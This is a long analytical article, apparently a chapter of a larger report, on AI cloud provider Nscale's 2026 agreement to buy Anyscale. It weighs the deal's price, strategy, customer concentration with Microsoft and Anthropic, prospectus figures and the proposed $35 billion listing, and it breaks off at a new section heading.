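Nscale took a much larger risk for its size than CoreWeave did. CoreWeave paid the equivalent of about half its 2024 revenue for Weights & Biases, and could have written off the purchase and remained much the same company. The reported price of Anyscale, $1.65 billion, was 50 times Nscale's 2025 revenue, and about six times its 2026 revenue if the second half of the year only matched the first. It was also about 11% of the valuation investors gave Nscale in March.

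CoreWeave also had far more machines to offer. It ended 2024 with about 360 megawatts in operation across 32 data centers, so customers who liked its software could hope to rent GPUs soon. By the third quarter of 2026 it had more than 1,700 megawatts running, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), and it was still short of capacity for inference. The Next Web points out that Anyscale's customers need capacity now, while Nscale's largest site won't start to open until 2027. Nscale will have to decide how many of its early GPUs to reserve for those customers, since a single large tenant would readily rent them all.

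Nscale has the advantage in the kind of software it is buying, though. Anyscale charges by the machine-hour, so most of its paying customers already rent computing power from someone. If a customer pays Anyscale $1 million a year, and that fee is half the cost of the machines, the customer also pays a cloud provider $2 million. Nscale would collect the full $3 million if that customer moved to its cloud. Weights & Biases gave CoreWeave no such direct link to cloud spending, because a team can use it to track a thousand experiments on computers the team already owns.

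But the same link makes Anyscale's customers harder to move. Many run it inside an Amazon, Google or Microsoft account where they also keep their data, and some are using up money they have already committed to that cloud. A Weights & Biases customer could try CoreWeave for one training run and leave everything else in place. An Anyscale customer can do the same with Nscale, but if the job reads hundreds of terabytes of video, the customer has to either copy the video to Nscale first or read it over a long-distance and possibly expensive connection.

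Amazon, Google and Microsoft also have more reason to object to Nscale owning Anyscale than to CoreWeave owning an experiment tracker. The tracker takes no GPU rental away from them as long as its users keep running their jobs on the same clouds. Nscale would profit most from Anyscale by moving whole jobs off the three companies' machines, and those companies are also Anyscale's main sales channels.

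## July 2026: the agreement and the reasons for it

Nscale and Anyscale announced the sale on 30 July 2026. Anyscale would keep its brand and continue serving its existing customers, who could run its software wherever they liked and, "over time", on Nscale's machines too. Nscale wrote in its press release that all of Anyscale's roughly 200 employees, in the United States, Europe and India, would join the company.

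The companies had signed a definitive agreement, which commits both to complete the sale once certain conditions are met. Regulators have to approve the sale, and the companies expected to complete it in the second half of 2026. Signing does not transfer ownership, as BTW Media points out, although The Stack reported the news as if Nscale had already bought Anyscale and "forked over" the money. Anyscale keeps its contracts, staff and products until the sale closes, and competition law generally forbids a buyer from running a company before owning it.

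Patience thought the deal was probably too small to reach the main antitrust thresholds, because the companies hadn't disclosed the terms. That is doubtful at the reported price, since US law generally requires companies to notify the authorities of purchases worth more than about $130 million. He may still be right that regulators won't object, because Nscale sold very little software like Anyscale's and its rivals can keep using Ray for free.

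### The price

The $1.65 billion figure comes from one person familiar with the matter who spoke to Bloomberg, and Nscale declined to give the terms, according to Reuters' *AI cloud provider Nscale to buy software startup Anyscale* (2026). The Next Web and SiliconANGLE also took the number from Bloomberg, so their reports don't independently confirm it. None of the three reports gives a split between cash and shares.

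How much Anyscale's owners receive depends heavily on the split. If Nscale paid entirely in new shares, valued as in its March funding round, they would get about 10% of the enlarged company. The title of IPO Watch's *Nvidia backs the next 25b AI IPO* suggests a listing at $25 billion, which would make their stake worth about $2.5 billion. At a $10 billion valuation, it would be worth about $1 billion. Rijo reports that Nscale expects nearly all its shareholders to agree not to sell for 180 days after the listing, so Anyscale's owners would probably have to wait.

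Nscale would have struggled to pay in cash. The price was about equal to all the new money from the March round, and the July credit line would cover only a little over half the price. Most of Nscale's other loans were for particular GPUs or sites, and it still had to buy most of the chips for Microsoft. My best guess is a payment mostly in shares, as CoreWeave made for Weights & Biases, but no public information confirms this. Nscale said in its September prospectus that it would use the proceeds of the listing for "general corporate purposes", which could include paying for Anyscale.

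| Compared with | Amount | The reported $1.65 billion is |
|---|---|---|
| Nscale's valuation in March 2026 | $14.6 billion | 11% of it |
| Anyscale's valuation in 2021 | $1 billion | 1.65 times as much |
| All the money Anyscale had raised | $259 million | 6.4 times as much |
| CoreWeave's price for Weights & Biases | $1.03 billion | 1.6 times as much |
| Anyscale's staff | about 200 people | $8.25 million for each |

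The most useful comparison would be with Anyscale's revenue, but its founders gave only a growth rate. If Anyscale took in $8.5 million in its latest quarter, Nscale is paying nearly 50 times its annualized revenue, which would be hard to justify unless the growth continued for years. If it took in $85 million, Nscale is paying about five times, and it would be hard to see why the owners sold so cheaply. Its quarterly revenue is probably somewhere between those two figures.

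The price works out to $8 million per employee, so Nscale also needs the staff to stay. Engineers who have spent years learning why Ray jobs fail on large clusters would take that knowledge with them if they left. Because Ray is free, a few of them could start a company that sells a managed version of it. They wouldn't have Anyscale's proprietary code or contracts, but they would know what to build. Buyers usually guard against this by giving important employees shares that they receive only if they stay for several years. BTW Media notes that Nscale and Anyscale disclosed no such arrangement, and Patience lists whether the engineers stay as the first thing to watch.

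### One platform from power to software

Nscale gave two reasons for the purchase. It wanted an "end-to-end AI platform", and it wanted more customers.

Josh Payne, Nscale's chief executive, said "Most infrastructure providers just buy GPUs and rent them," whereas "We build and own every layer ourselves". His claim about Nscale was an exaggeration. *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Nscale had five data centers running in September and shared four of them with other organizations. Keerti Melkote, Anyscale's chief executive, said the two companies were creating "the first full-stack AI hyperscaler". The word "first" is hard to defend, because Google has for years designed its own AI chips, run its own data centers and sold its own AI software.

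The engineering case for the deal is stronger than the slogans. Some of Nscale's newest machines are racks of 72 Nvidia GPUs, with fast links inside each rack and slower ones between racks. Suppose a training job runs on 64 GPUs in one rack, and each step takes eight seconds of calculation and one second to exchange results. If the scheduler instead splits the job between two racks, and the links between them are nine times slower, the exchange takes nine seconds. Each step then takes 17 seconds instead of nine, so the customer pays almost twice as much to train the same model.

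Better information about failures would help too, though probably less. A GPU often shows memory errors before it breaks down, and the data center's monitoring system can detect them. If that system could warn Ray, Ray could move the work before the GPU failed. Suppose a job on 500 GPUs crashes once a day and loses half an hour of work. At $3 an hour per GPU, the crash costs $750, about 2% of the day's rent, so warnings that prevented half the crashes would save about 1% of the rent.

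Neither improvement requires Nscale to own Anyscale, since a cloud provider can share such information with any software company. I think the best argument for joint ownership is that it helps Nscale decide what to build. As the earlier example of the idle GPU showed, a job often needs more CPUs than the GPU machines contain. A company that runs both the scheduler and the data center can measure how often this happens and put more CPU machines in the next cluster, whereas Anyscale on its own could only have advised a cloud provider to do so.

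Since the companies have published no measurements, BTW Media suggests that customers ask for the cost per completed job, how long jobs wait in the queue and how quickly jobs recover from failures. It also warns that a gain could come from newer chips more than from the software. A fair test would be to run the same job on the same chips, once with the ordinary Anyscale platform and once with the version designed for Nscale.

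If such improvements do appear, Nscale will have to choose who gets them.

| Where Anyscale puts an improvement | Who can use it | What Nscale gains |
|---|---|---|
| In free Ray | Everyone, including CoreWeave and Amazon | Goodwill, and perhaps a head start of a few months |
| In the paid platform on every cloud | Anyscale's customers anywhere | More software fees |
| In the paid platform on Nscale's machines only | Nscale's tenants | A reason to rent from Nscale |

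Only the last of these gives Nscale's data centers an advantage over other clouds, and it is the hardest to reconcile with Anyscale's promise of portability. Some of that advantage may arise without anyone breaking the promise, because software tuned for the layout of one company's racks may bring little benefit on another's.

Patience similarly objects that the purchase by itself gives Nscale no lasting protection from competitors, because Ray also runs well on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. He sees the value in Anyscale's engineers and in what they could design with Nscale's engineers. He thinks winning even a small share of the jobs that need software and hardware to fit closely together would be significant.

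Nscale could also hope for better profit margins. The Next Web argues that renting out GPUs by the hour is a commodity business, because every rival buys the same Nvidia systems, and that the profit is in the software that runs on them. According to BTW Media, such software helps keep customers because a company that adopts a platform builds its access rules, data pipelines and procedures for handling failures around it, and has to test them all again if it leaves.

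Anyscale ties customers to its platform, but they can run that platform on any large cloud. A customer who would never give up the platform could still move its jobs from Nscale to Google for a lower price. Platform fees may therefore become a steadier source of income for Nscale than GPU rent.

### More customers

Nscale wrote twice in its press release that Anyscale's software "expands Nscale's customer base". It named the healthcare, e-commerce and robotics industries, where companies might process images and documents, fine-tune language models on their own data, or run AI agents based on open models. Dan Bathurst, Nscale's product chief, said an engineer could now use Nscale as "a one-stop shop" for training, fine-tuning and inference.

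All this assumes that many companies want to build AI systems themselves. Melkote said they do, "Companies are moving beyond simply using AI to actually building their own." Cursor is some evidence for this. It became known for a code editor that ran other companies' models, but it now has its own model, Composer, which Anyscale's post about the sale listed among those built with Ray. A company like Cursor has millions of users and a lot of its own data, so a cheaper or better-fitting model can be worth the cost of building it.

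A hospital has less to gain. It might spend six months fine-tuning an open model to read its doctors' letters, then find that the latest general model from Anthropic or OpenAI reads them better without tuning. It would then pay by the token and need neither Ray nor Anyscale. Nscale might still earn money by renting data centers to the developers of those general models, but buying Anyscale wouldn't have helped it do that. Hospitals with strict privacy rules, or with data unlike anything on the internet, would have better reasons to fine-tune their own models.

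Anyscale's existing customers should be the easiest for Nscale to win over. They know the software, and some may try Nscale when their usual cloud runs short of GPUs.

The extra profit may be smaller than the extra revenue suggests. In the earlier example, a customer pays Anyscale $1 million a year and a cloud provider $2 million. If that customer moves to Nscale, and Nscale keeps a fifth of the rent after costs, Nscale gains $400,000 a year. A hundred such customers would bring in $40 million a year. Nscale needs $165 million a year to earn 10% on the reported price, so most of the return would have to come from software fees or from customers who are new to both companies.

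Many of Anyscale's customers also have a good reason to stay with their current cloud provider. Suppose a company has committed to spend $10 million a year on Azure, and $2 million of that goes on the machines for its Anyscale jobs. Nscale offers to run the jobs for $1.6 million, a 20% discount. If the company accepts and finds no other use for its Azure money, it still owes Microsoft the full $10 million, so its total bill rises by 16% to $11.6 million. Nscale would do better to approach the company when the Azure commitment is about to end, or to look for start-ups that never made one.

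Nscale could try to win customers by dropping the Anyscale fee for anyone who uses its machines. The customer who pays $3 million in all would then pay $2 million, without Nscale cutting its GPU prices. Whether Nscale should do this depends on how full its data centers are. If they are full, it gives up a $1 million fee to get rent that someone else would have paid anyway. If the GPUs would otherwise sit idle, it gives up $1 million to collect $2 million, at little extra cost. A free platform for Nscale's GPU customers is therefore much more likely in a glut than in the shortage of 2026, and Patience is right to watch for it.

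Nscale also had to find spare computing capacity. The Next Web reported a week after the agreement that the company had about 25,000 chips running and about 264,000 more under contract that it had not yet switched on. Customers had already reserved those chips.

### Less dependence on a few contracts

Nscale's announcement didn't mention its dependence on Microsoft. The idea that Anyscale would reduce this dependence is an inference, though an obvious one from Nscale's accounts. Patience comes close to making it when he writes that Coinbase, Runway and Bedrock Robotics give Nscale "validation" beyond its current GPU customers.

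Having many small customers is safer than having a single large one if the customers leave for unrelated reasons. If a company has 100 equal customers, and each has a separate 10% chance of leaving in a given year, it can expect to lose about ten and will very rarely lose more than 20. A company with one customer and the same odds has a 10% chance of losing all its business that year. But AI start-ups depend on money from the same kind of investors, so in a slump many could cut their spending in the same few months, while Microsoft would probably keep paying its bills.

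The bigger problem is the number of small customers Nscale would need. A week after the agreement, Nscale's headline figure for contracted revenue was $51 billion. Spread evenly over six years, that is $8.5 billion a year, nearly all of it from very large customers. Small customers would have to bring in about $940 million a year to supply a tenth of Nscale's revenue. If each paid $3 million, as in the example, Nscale would need about 315 of them.

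At $2.50 per GPU-hour, each of those customers would be renting about 91 GPUs around the clock. Together they would need nearly 29,000, more than all the chips Nscale had running in August 2026. The company could set aside that many once its big sites open, but it would have to turn down some large tenants, whom its lenders may prefer.

The purchase could lower Microsoft's share of Nscale's reported revenue much sooner than it reduces Nscale's dependence on Microsoft. Once the sale closes, Nscale can count Anyscale's revenue even if no Anyscale customer rents a GPU from Nscale. Nscale's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $140.6 million. If Microsoft supplied 73% of that, as it did in 2025, another $20 million from Anyscale would have lowered Microsoft's share to 64%. The effect would fade as the big sites opened and Microsoft's payments grew.

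I find the long-run argument more convincing. When Microsoft's contracts end in the early 2030s, Nscale will have many old GPUs that Microsoft may not want. Small customers who run trained models can often use older chips if the price is low enough. But Nscale will have those customers only if it has spent the preceding years finding them, and Anyscale's sales staff and software would give it a start.

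### Software that lets customers rent fewer GPUs

Anyscale's software is supposed to get more work out of each GPU. That seems to conflict with Nscale's business of renting GPUs out, because customers would pay less for each job. In the earlier example, better use of one GPU cut the rent for a job from $12 to $3.

The effect on total rent depends on whether the customer has more work to do. A hospital with ten million old scans will stop when it has cleaned all of them. A company training a video model always has another experiment to run, and if each one costs half as much, it may run three times as many. Runway and Bedrock Robotics are probably closer to the video company, as are most customers who spend enough on GPUs to care about efficiency.

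During a GPU shortage, software that helps customers use fewer GPU hours is unlikely to reduce Nscale's sales, because other customers are waiting to rent the hours saved. Nscale also couldn't keep its customers inefficient by staying out of software, since they can install Ray themselves for free or move to a cloud that offers something better.

Anyscale already has a milder form of this conflict, though its revenue still grew. It charges by the machine-hour, so when its paid version of Ray finishes the image test in 44% less time than the free one, Anyscale bills for 44% fewer hours.

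The conflict would arise if GPUs were plentiful and many customers rented them by the hour to do a fixed amount of work. Nscale could then keep part of the benefit by charging by the token for more of its services.

### Neutrality and Microsoft

*Anyscale on Azure*, a Microsoft web page, advertises Anyscale's platform as a service that runs on Azure's managed Kubernetes. Once Nscale owns Anyscale, the software fee from those sales will go to a competitor, and Microsoft's sales staff will be introducing their customers to a company that wants to rent them GPUs.

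The Energy Mag says neutrality between clouds may be important to Anyscale's business, and Anyscale calls portability "core to our roadmap". But BTW Media argues that a platform can support every cloud and still favor one. For example, new features might reach Nscale's machines six months before other clouds, or support staff might answer Nscale's tenants first. Anyscale also knows roughly how much computing power its customers use, which could help Nscale find sales leads. The companies have published no rules on any of this, such as a commitment to offer equal features everywhere or to ask customers before moving their jobs.

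Customers have some protection even without such rules. If the platform got noticeably worse on Azure, a company could go back to free Ray, though it would lose the dashboards and the faster runtime. Nscale would also be foolish to annoy the customers it paid for just to fill a few hundred GPUs.

Microsoft has more power over Nscale than any of these customers. Its first agreement at Narvik was worth $6.2 billion, while the example customer's machines bring in $2 million a year. To match that contract, Nscale would need to take the equivalent of 3,100 such customers from Azure for a year. I expect Nscale to be very cautious about recruiting Azure's customers and bolder with Amazon's. Microsoft's importance helps keep Anyscale neutral on Azure, but it also limits how many new tenants Nscale can get from Azure.

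Microsoft's and Nscale's interests are also less opposed than they look. Microsoft rents GPUs from Nscale because it can't build data centers fast enough for its own customers. It could use some of those GPUs for Azure customers who run Anyscale. Nscale would then receive both the rent from Microsoft and the software fee, while Microsoft would keep the customer and earn the difference between its price and Nscale's.

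Microsoft has the skills to replace Anyscale if it wants to drop it. Anyscale lists MAI, Microsoft's own family of models, among those built with Ray, so Microsoft already has engineers who know the software well. Google and Amazon surely do too. None of the three would need to remove Anyscale from its marketplace. Their sales staff could start recommending something else, and outsiders might not notice for a year.

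Nscale therefore has to decide how closely to combine the two companies. If it leaves Anyscale alone, the other clouds will have little to complain about, but there will be less joint design and fewer customers will move to Nscale. If it merges the sales teams and builds the best features for its own racks, it may get more of both but lose some of the business it paid for. BTW Media doubts that Nscale can choose without giving something up. The announcement promises to change nothing at first but doesn't otherwise indicate which approach Nscale prefers.

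### The listing as a motive

Nscale negotiated the purchase while preparing to go public. After submitting its confidential draft in February, it sent the SEC amended versions in May, June and August. It filed publicly on 18 September, seven weeks after the agreement with Anyscale. In August, according to Deutscher, Bloomberg's sources said Nscale was seeking up to $3 billion from the listing.

Owning a software company helps in a listing pitch. An investor comparing Nscale with CoreWeave would see two companies renting out the same Nvidia chips, and might ask why anyone should buy shares in Nscale when CoreWeave had far more chips running. Payne could answer that Nscale owned the power and employed Ray's creators. He could also name customers other than Microsoft.

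Investors also often pay more for software revenue, because it needs less equipment and tends to earn better margins. If they valued a GPU cloud at four times its yearly revenue and a software company at 15 times, $100 million of software revenue would add $1.5 billion to the company's value, while $100 million of rental revenue would add $400 million. Nscale would only get the higher valuation if investors treated Anyscale as a separate business, and they may ignore it because it is small compared with the data centers.

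IPO Watch, a newsletter about stock-market listings, said Nscale was following "the same playbook" as CoreWeave, which agreed to buy Weights & Biases just before its own listing. The deals are very similar, but that doesn't show why either buyer made its deal.

The advisers' roles provide a little more evidence. Goldman Sachs was Nscale's lead financial adviser on the purchase, Morgan Stanley also advised, and both are among the three banks leading the share sale. Banks that expect to sell a company's shares have a reason to encourage purchases that would make them easier to sell. Nscale's law firm also worked on both deals, and Latham & Watkins (2026) lists two capital-markets partners among the lawyers who advised on the Anyscale purchase. Nscale would have needed such advice if it was paying in shares, and in any case it had to describe the purchase correctly in its prospectus. Large companies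 often use the same banks and lawyers for different deals, so the overlap shows only that the people arranging the purchase knew about the listing.

The price suggests that the listing was not the main reason for the deal. Nscale agreed to give up a tenth of itself, which would be unlikely if it only wanted a good story for investors, because it could have announced a partnership with Anyscale for almost nothing and put the same names in its investor presentation. Nscale had also been promising better software since 2024, before it hired a bank for the listing, and its own products still had a gap that Anyscale's would fill.

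The listing may have affected the timing of the deal more than the decision to make it. If Nscale was paying in shares, Anyscale's owners would have found them more attractive with a public market only months away. Anyscale's owners also had a strong quarter to show a buyer, which made it a good time to sell whatever the buyer's plans. Nscale could tell investors about the purchase before they had to value the company.

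Four weeks after agreeing to buy Anyscale, Nscale signed a contract with Anthropic that became the main new item in its pitch. The contract is worth up to $44.6 billion, 27 times the reported price of Anyscale.

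## August and September 2026: new contracts and the prospectus

Aker (2026), Nscale's Norwegian shareholder, gave the first news of the Anthropic contract on 26 August, when it announced that Nscale would supply about $45 billion of computing capacity at Monarch, the West Virginia campus, to a customer it didn't name. A source told Reuters that the customer was Anthropic, according to Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract*, and Nscale confirmed this in its prospectus three weeks later.

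The Anthropic contract roughly doubled the total value of Nscale's contracts and gave it a second customer as large as Microsoft. Software probably mattered little to Anthropic, which employs its own systems engineers and was buying chips, power and a building, much as Microsoft had.

### Anthropic takes Microsoft's place at Monarch

*Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the contract runs for six years and covers about 460 megawatts. Anthropic will take the first of three buildings, where Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips should start running in late 2027. If Nscale keeps the density it had planned for Microsoft there, Anthropic would get roughly 147,000 GPUs and pay an average of $7.4 billion a year, or about $5.80 per GPU-hour.

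Microsoft had withdrawn from its letter of intent for Monarch earlier in the summer. Google also declined the deal, according to The Next Web's *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* (2026). As at Narvik, Nscale quickly found another tenant, but this time the replacement, Anthropic, was less creditworthy than Microsoft. Microsoft could pay for an idle building with income from its other businesses. Anthropic sells little besides AI, so a slump in AI demand could leave it short of money just when Nscale would find it hardest to let the building to anyone else.

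Anthropic needed the capacity in 2026. Data Centre Review reports that rising demand had forced it to tighten usage limits on Claude earlier in the year. But Anthropic also has contracts worth $50 billion with Fluidstack and $45 billion with SpaceX, according to Stanciuc. Including Nscale's, the contracts total about $140 billion.

Nscale also has to pay for the building before it can collect any rent. Rijo reports that Nscale itself said no one had yet committed financing for the Anthropic project. Anthropic can reportedly terminate the contract if Nscale doesn't secure the money in time. Lenders will want the contract as security, but the contract depends on their loans, so Nscale has to settle both at about the same time.

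The November version of the prospectus put the amount still needed at $30 billion or more, according to Dina. If all of this is for Anthropic's building, and Nscale borrows it at 7.5% and repays it evenly over the six years, interest would come to roughly $7 billion. After Nscale repaid the loan with interest, about $8 billion of Anthropic's $44.6 billion would be left for electricity, staff, repairs and profit. Electricity would cost $1.2 billion of that at five cents a kilowatt-hour.

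Nscale would still own the building and the old chips after six years, and the building at least should be worth something. But the margin is thin for a project of this size. Another $5 billion in construction costs would use up most of it, and Nscale will probably have to pay more than the roughly 7.5% interest that lenders were discussing with CoreWeave, a much larger company.

The power supply is another risk, because Monarch can't fall back on the public grid if its generators arrive late. The first two gigawatts are due in the first half of 2028, slightly after Anthropic's first chips. The schedule could still work, because Anthropic's building would need only about 230 of the roughly 1,000 generators, plus some spares.

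### A robot maker rents GPUs

Nscale's other new customer was Figure, which makes humanoid robots. Figure committed to an initial $3.5 billion of computing and said it intended to raise that above $6 billion. Nscale would install up to 100,000 Vera Rubin GPUs for it in Barstow, Texas, starting in the second half of 2027. The two companies also plan to explore using humanoid robots in Nscale's supply chain.

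Figure resembles Anyscale's customers more than Microsoft or Anthropic does. It says its new training dataset is growing by 35 minutes of data every second, or about 50,000 hours a day. If much of that data is video, Ray is well suited to preparing it. Figure didn't mention Ray or Anyscale in its announcement, and it may have its own tools. If Figure starts paying for the Anyscale platform in Barstow, Nscale will have a large customer for both its GPUs and its software, as it said it wanted in July.

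The contract is less solid than its size suggests, because Nscale is also investing in Figure. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised Nscale on the deal, confirms that Nscale will become a shareholder. Figure's announcement doesn't give the size of the investment. Suppose it is $500 million and Figure spends all of it on GPU rent. Nscale would report $500 million in revenue, but the cash was its own, so it would have exchanged GPU time for Figure shares. That could be a good trade if the robots sell, but a bank would still lend less against this contract than against one with Microsoft.

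### What the prospectus shows

Nscale filed its prospectus publicly on 18 September for a listing on the New York Stock Exchange under the ticker NSCL. It left the price and number of shares blank, as companies usually do at this stage. US rules let young companies show two years of audited accounts instead of three, and Nscale was only a little over two years old.

The table combines figures from Rijo, Dina, EconoTimes and 金融界's *AI“新云”运营商Nscale(NSCL.US)冲刺美股IPO* (2026).

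| | Earlier figure | Latest figure in September |
|---|---|---|
| Contract value, active and contracted | $38.0 billion (end of 2025) | $103.4 billion (31 August 2026) |
| Contract value, active only | $0.5 billion (end of 2025) | $2.6 billion (31 August 2026) |
| Revenue | $10.4 million (first half of 2025) | $140.6 million (first half of 2026) |
| Direct costs, excluding depreciation | $7.8 million | $189.6 million |
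| Product and technology costs | $7.9 million | $51.3 million |
| Net loss | $368.9 million | $1,020.1 million |

*Nscale IPO filing reveals $1.02bn loss, 1,252% revenue surge* (Holloway, 2026) gives the correct growth rate, but Nscale's revenue grew from only $10.4 million. In mid-2026, CoreWeave was taking in that much about every nine hours.

Nscale's direct costs exceeded its revenue, even before depreciation on its chips. A GPU cloud often pays for space, power and staff at a new site before the customer starts paying, so the gap may narrow as the sites fill up. But direct costs and product spending together exceeded revenue by only $100 million, about a tenth of the net loss.

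Interest is unlikely to account for much of the rest, because Nscale owed only $137.4 million at the end of June, according to Bloomberg figures that Dina cites. Nscale had announced billions in loans by then but had hardly begun to draw them. Depreciation can't account for all of it either. Even if each of Nscale's 25,000 working GPUs had cost $115,000 to set up, as its newer ones probably did, writing them off over five years would add less than $300 million to the loss each half-year. More than $600 million of the loss must have come from other items. These may include administration, share-based pay and non-cash accounting charges, so the loss is a poor guide to how fast Nscale was spending money.

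Nscale had about 25,000 GPUs running and 461,000 "active and contracted". The second figure includes the first, so Nscale still had to install about 95% of the total. Deutscher instead treats the 461,000 as additional to the running chips. The total had been 289,000 in early August, according to The Next Web, and Anthropic's order probably accounts for most of the increase.

Nscale also said it owned or controlled more than 10 gigawatts of power, 金融界 reports. Customers had signed for much less. EconoTimes reports 1.37 gigawatts of running and contracted capacity combined. Much of the rest is presumably at Monarch.

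An unconfirmed backlog figure of $56.4 billion has also circulated. A backlog below the total contract value is plausible, because a strict backlog can leave out amounts that a customer is free to cancel, while total contract value may include the maximum that a customer could pay. The two figures differ by $47.0 billion, slightly more than the Anthropic contract. The lower figure could therefore exclude Anthropic until the financing is in place, although the match may be a coincidence.

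Software is a small part of these accounts. Nscale's spending on product and technology had risen more than sixfold in a year, before it took on any of Anyscale's roughly 200 employees. If each of them costs $300,000 a year, they will add $30 million every six months, raising this spending by more than half. Nscale's plans for the money from the listing include "technology development" but put data center projects first.

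Nscale would also have to absorb Anyscale while finishing 11 data center projects and reorganizing itself. Its new parent company still had to become a public limited company before the listing. Anyscale's managers may find it hard to get attention, because a month's delay to Anthropic's building would postpone about $620 million in revenue, probably more than Anyscale earns in a year.

### Two customers with 85% of the contracts

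Microsoft and Anthropic had signed contracts worth a combined total of up to $88.4 billion, according to Rijo. Subtracting Anthropic's $44.6 billion leaves $43.8 billion for Microsoft.

| Customer | Contract value on 31 August 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $44.6 billion | 43% |
| Microsoft | $43.8 billion | 42% |
| Everyone else | $15.0 billion | 15% |

Nscale became less dependent on Microsoft during August. Early in the month, its contracts totaled about $51 billion. If Microsoft's were already worth $43.8 billion, they made up 86% of the total, about twice their share at the end of the month. CoreWeave's backlog had similarly become less concentrated in one customer in 2025, after OpenAI and Meta signed contracts.

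But Nscale's two largest customers still accounted for 85% of the contract value. For their share to fall to half, other customers' contracts would have to grow from $15.0 billion to $88.4 billion, an increase of $73.4 billion, or 21 more contracts the size of Figure's first commitment.

Anyscale's customers can't plausibly supply that much. If each one paid Nscale $3 million a year for software and GPUs, as in the earlier example, and committed for five years, each contract would be worth $15 million and Nscale would need about 4,900 of them. At 91 GPUs each, these customers would need about 445,000 GPUs, nearly as many as Nscale had running and contracted for all its customers.

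The $15.0 billion may not include Figure's contract. Latham & Watkins published its notice about Figure on 4 September, after the date of the count, although Deutscher says Nscale announced the contract a day before Anthropic's. If the total excludes Figure, adding its $3.5 billion lowers the two customers' share from 85% to 83%.

The share could also fall because one of the two cancels or reduces an order, which would not be an improvement. If Anthropic terminated its contract, for example, the total would fall to $58.8 billion and Microsoft would make up about 74% of it.

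Microsoft's share of revenue will probably stay high for longer than its share of contract value, because Anthropic's contract counted towards the total from the day it was signed, but Anthropic won't pay for computing until late 2027. If all the contracts are equally long, and Nscale has switched on half of Microsoft's capacity and half of everyone else's except Anthropic's shortly before Monarch opens, Microsoft would supply about 74% of revenue. That is almost the same as its 73% in 2025, although Microsoft has only 42% of contract value. Its share would be higher if Figure's GPUs were late.

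Once Monarch is running, Microsoft's share of Nscale's revenue could fall quickly. With every contract fully running, Nscale would earn about $17 billion a year, with Microsoft and Anthropic each paying a little over $7 billion. Investors who look only at revenue would see Nscale's dependence on Microsoft drop over a few months, more than a year after the contract that caused it.

Small customers can distort the comparison in the other direction. A customer who rents GPUs by the hour, or pays Anyscale monthly without a commitment, adds to revenue but not to contract value. If Anyscale grows mostly through such customers, its effect will be easier to see in revenue. An extra $100 million a year from them would be noticeable next to Nscale's 2026 revenue but negligible next to $17 billion.

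### Nvidia as supplier and investor

In September Nscale also agreed to sell $3.36 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that will turn into shares when the listing is complete. The investment firm Third Point led the deal, and Apollo, Citadel and the Abu Dhabi Investment Council also took part, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nscale closed a $3.36B pre-IPO round led by Third Point*. Nscale had hoped to raise $3.5 billion.

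The September prospectus disclosed $1 billion from Nvidia, but Bloomberg found in the November version that Nvidia had committed $2 billion, Dina reports. That is about 60% of the total funding. In early September, The Next Web had reported talks about $1.5 billion from a group led by Third Point and about $2 billion from Nvidia. If Nvidia committed the full amount discussed, the other investors provided about $1.36 billion and account for the whole shortfall from the roughly $3.5 billion under discussion.

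Nvidia can expect some of the money back as chip orders, as with its earlier investments in Nscale. The chips for the full 1.35-gigawatt campus would cost $47 billion, according to planning documents cited in Stanciuc's report on the Anthropic contract. The chips for Anthropic's building would be a third of that, about $16 billion, or eight times Nvidia's investment in the notes.

Nscale wrote that Nvidia, despite its support, need not "give us priority allocation, favorable pricing or early access to new products", according to Dina. Nvidia will hold a special class of non-voting shares, but Nscale will still depend on it for nearly all its new chips.

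Nvidia has made many such investments. Stanciuc writes that it holds about $99 billion of shares in companies that buy its chips. If demand for AI computing fell, Nvidia would lose sales and also lose money on those shares, and it might stop investing in its customers when they most needed the money.

The notes also affect what new shareholders get. They convert at a discount of at least 10% to the listing price, and the conversion price stops rising once Nscale's valuation passes $30 billion. The table assumes a flat 15% discount and ignores interest.

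| Valuation at listing | Valuation at which the notes convert | Value of the shares received for $3.36 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $17.0 billion | $3.95 billion |
| $30 billion | $25.5 billion | $3.95 billion |
| $35 billion | $25.5 billion | $4.61 billion |

Stanciuc says nobody has explained what happens between $30 billion and the $35 billion that Nscale reportedly wanted. On these assumptions, the noteholders' profit at $35 billion is about $1.25 billion, twice as much as at $30 billion. It comes at the expense of the other shareholders, whose stake shrinks further.

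The notes help to pay for Monarch, which needs $30 billion. Together with another $3 billion from the listing, they would give Nscale about $6.4 billion, a little over a fifth of that amount. Nscale would have to borrow most of the rest, and it has other sites to build.

### The case for $35 billion

A valuation of $35 billion would be 2.4 times the one investors agreed to in March. According to The Next Web, optimists justify paying more mainly by arguing that Nscale controls the power, buildings, chips and now the software, so it should earn more than a company that only rents out GPUs. According to The Week's *Nscale’s $35bn IPO* (2026), Payne promises "a fully vertically integrated platform".

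Power is the strongest part of this argument. A company with a suitable site and its own generators can sell to whichever large customer is short of capacity, and Nscale found a replacement tenant twice in 2026. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that shares in Oslo-listed Aker rose on news of the Anthropic contract and were up about 110% for the year, although Aker also owns other businesses.

The Information's *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* is much more critical, calling Nscale a "puny, relatively new entrant" whose growth and backlog look promising only "at first blush". The prospectus supports the criticism. Nscale had five data centers running and more than ten still in progress, and less than 3% of its contract value was in service. It had never built anything close to the size of Monarch.

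Most of the contract value will go to chipmakers, builders and lenders, so the $35 billion valuation doesn't necessarily allow for this risk just because it is about a third of that value. If Nscale delivers everything and keeps 20% after all its costs, it would earn about $21 billion over the life of the contracts. That margin is a generous assumption, given that CoreWeave was still making a net loss in 2025. A buyer at $35 billion would need another $14 billion, plus a return for waiting and for the risk of delays, from business that Nscale hasn't signed yet.

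That business could come from the other two buildings at Monarch, from renewals in the 2030s or from software. If investors valued software at 15 times yearly revenue, as in the earlier example, Nscale would need more than $900 million a year in software revenue to justify the missing $14 billion. Anyscale's revenue was probably well under half of that. The Week reports that FT Alphaville thought the $35 billion looked "heroic". At that price, buyers would mostly be betting on more contracts like Anthropic's.

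## October to December 2026: Microsoft's withdrawals and the uncertain listing

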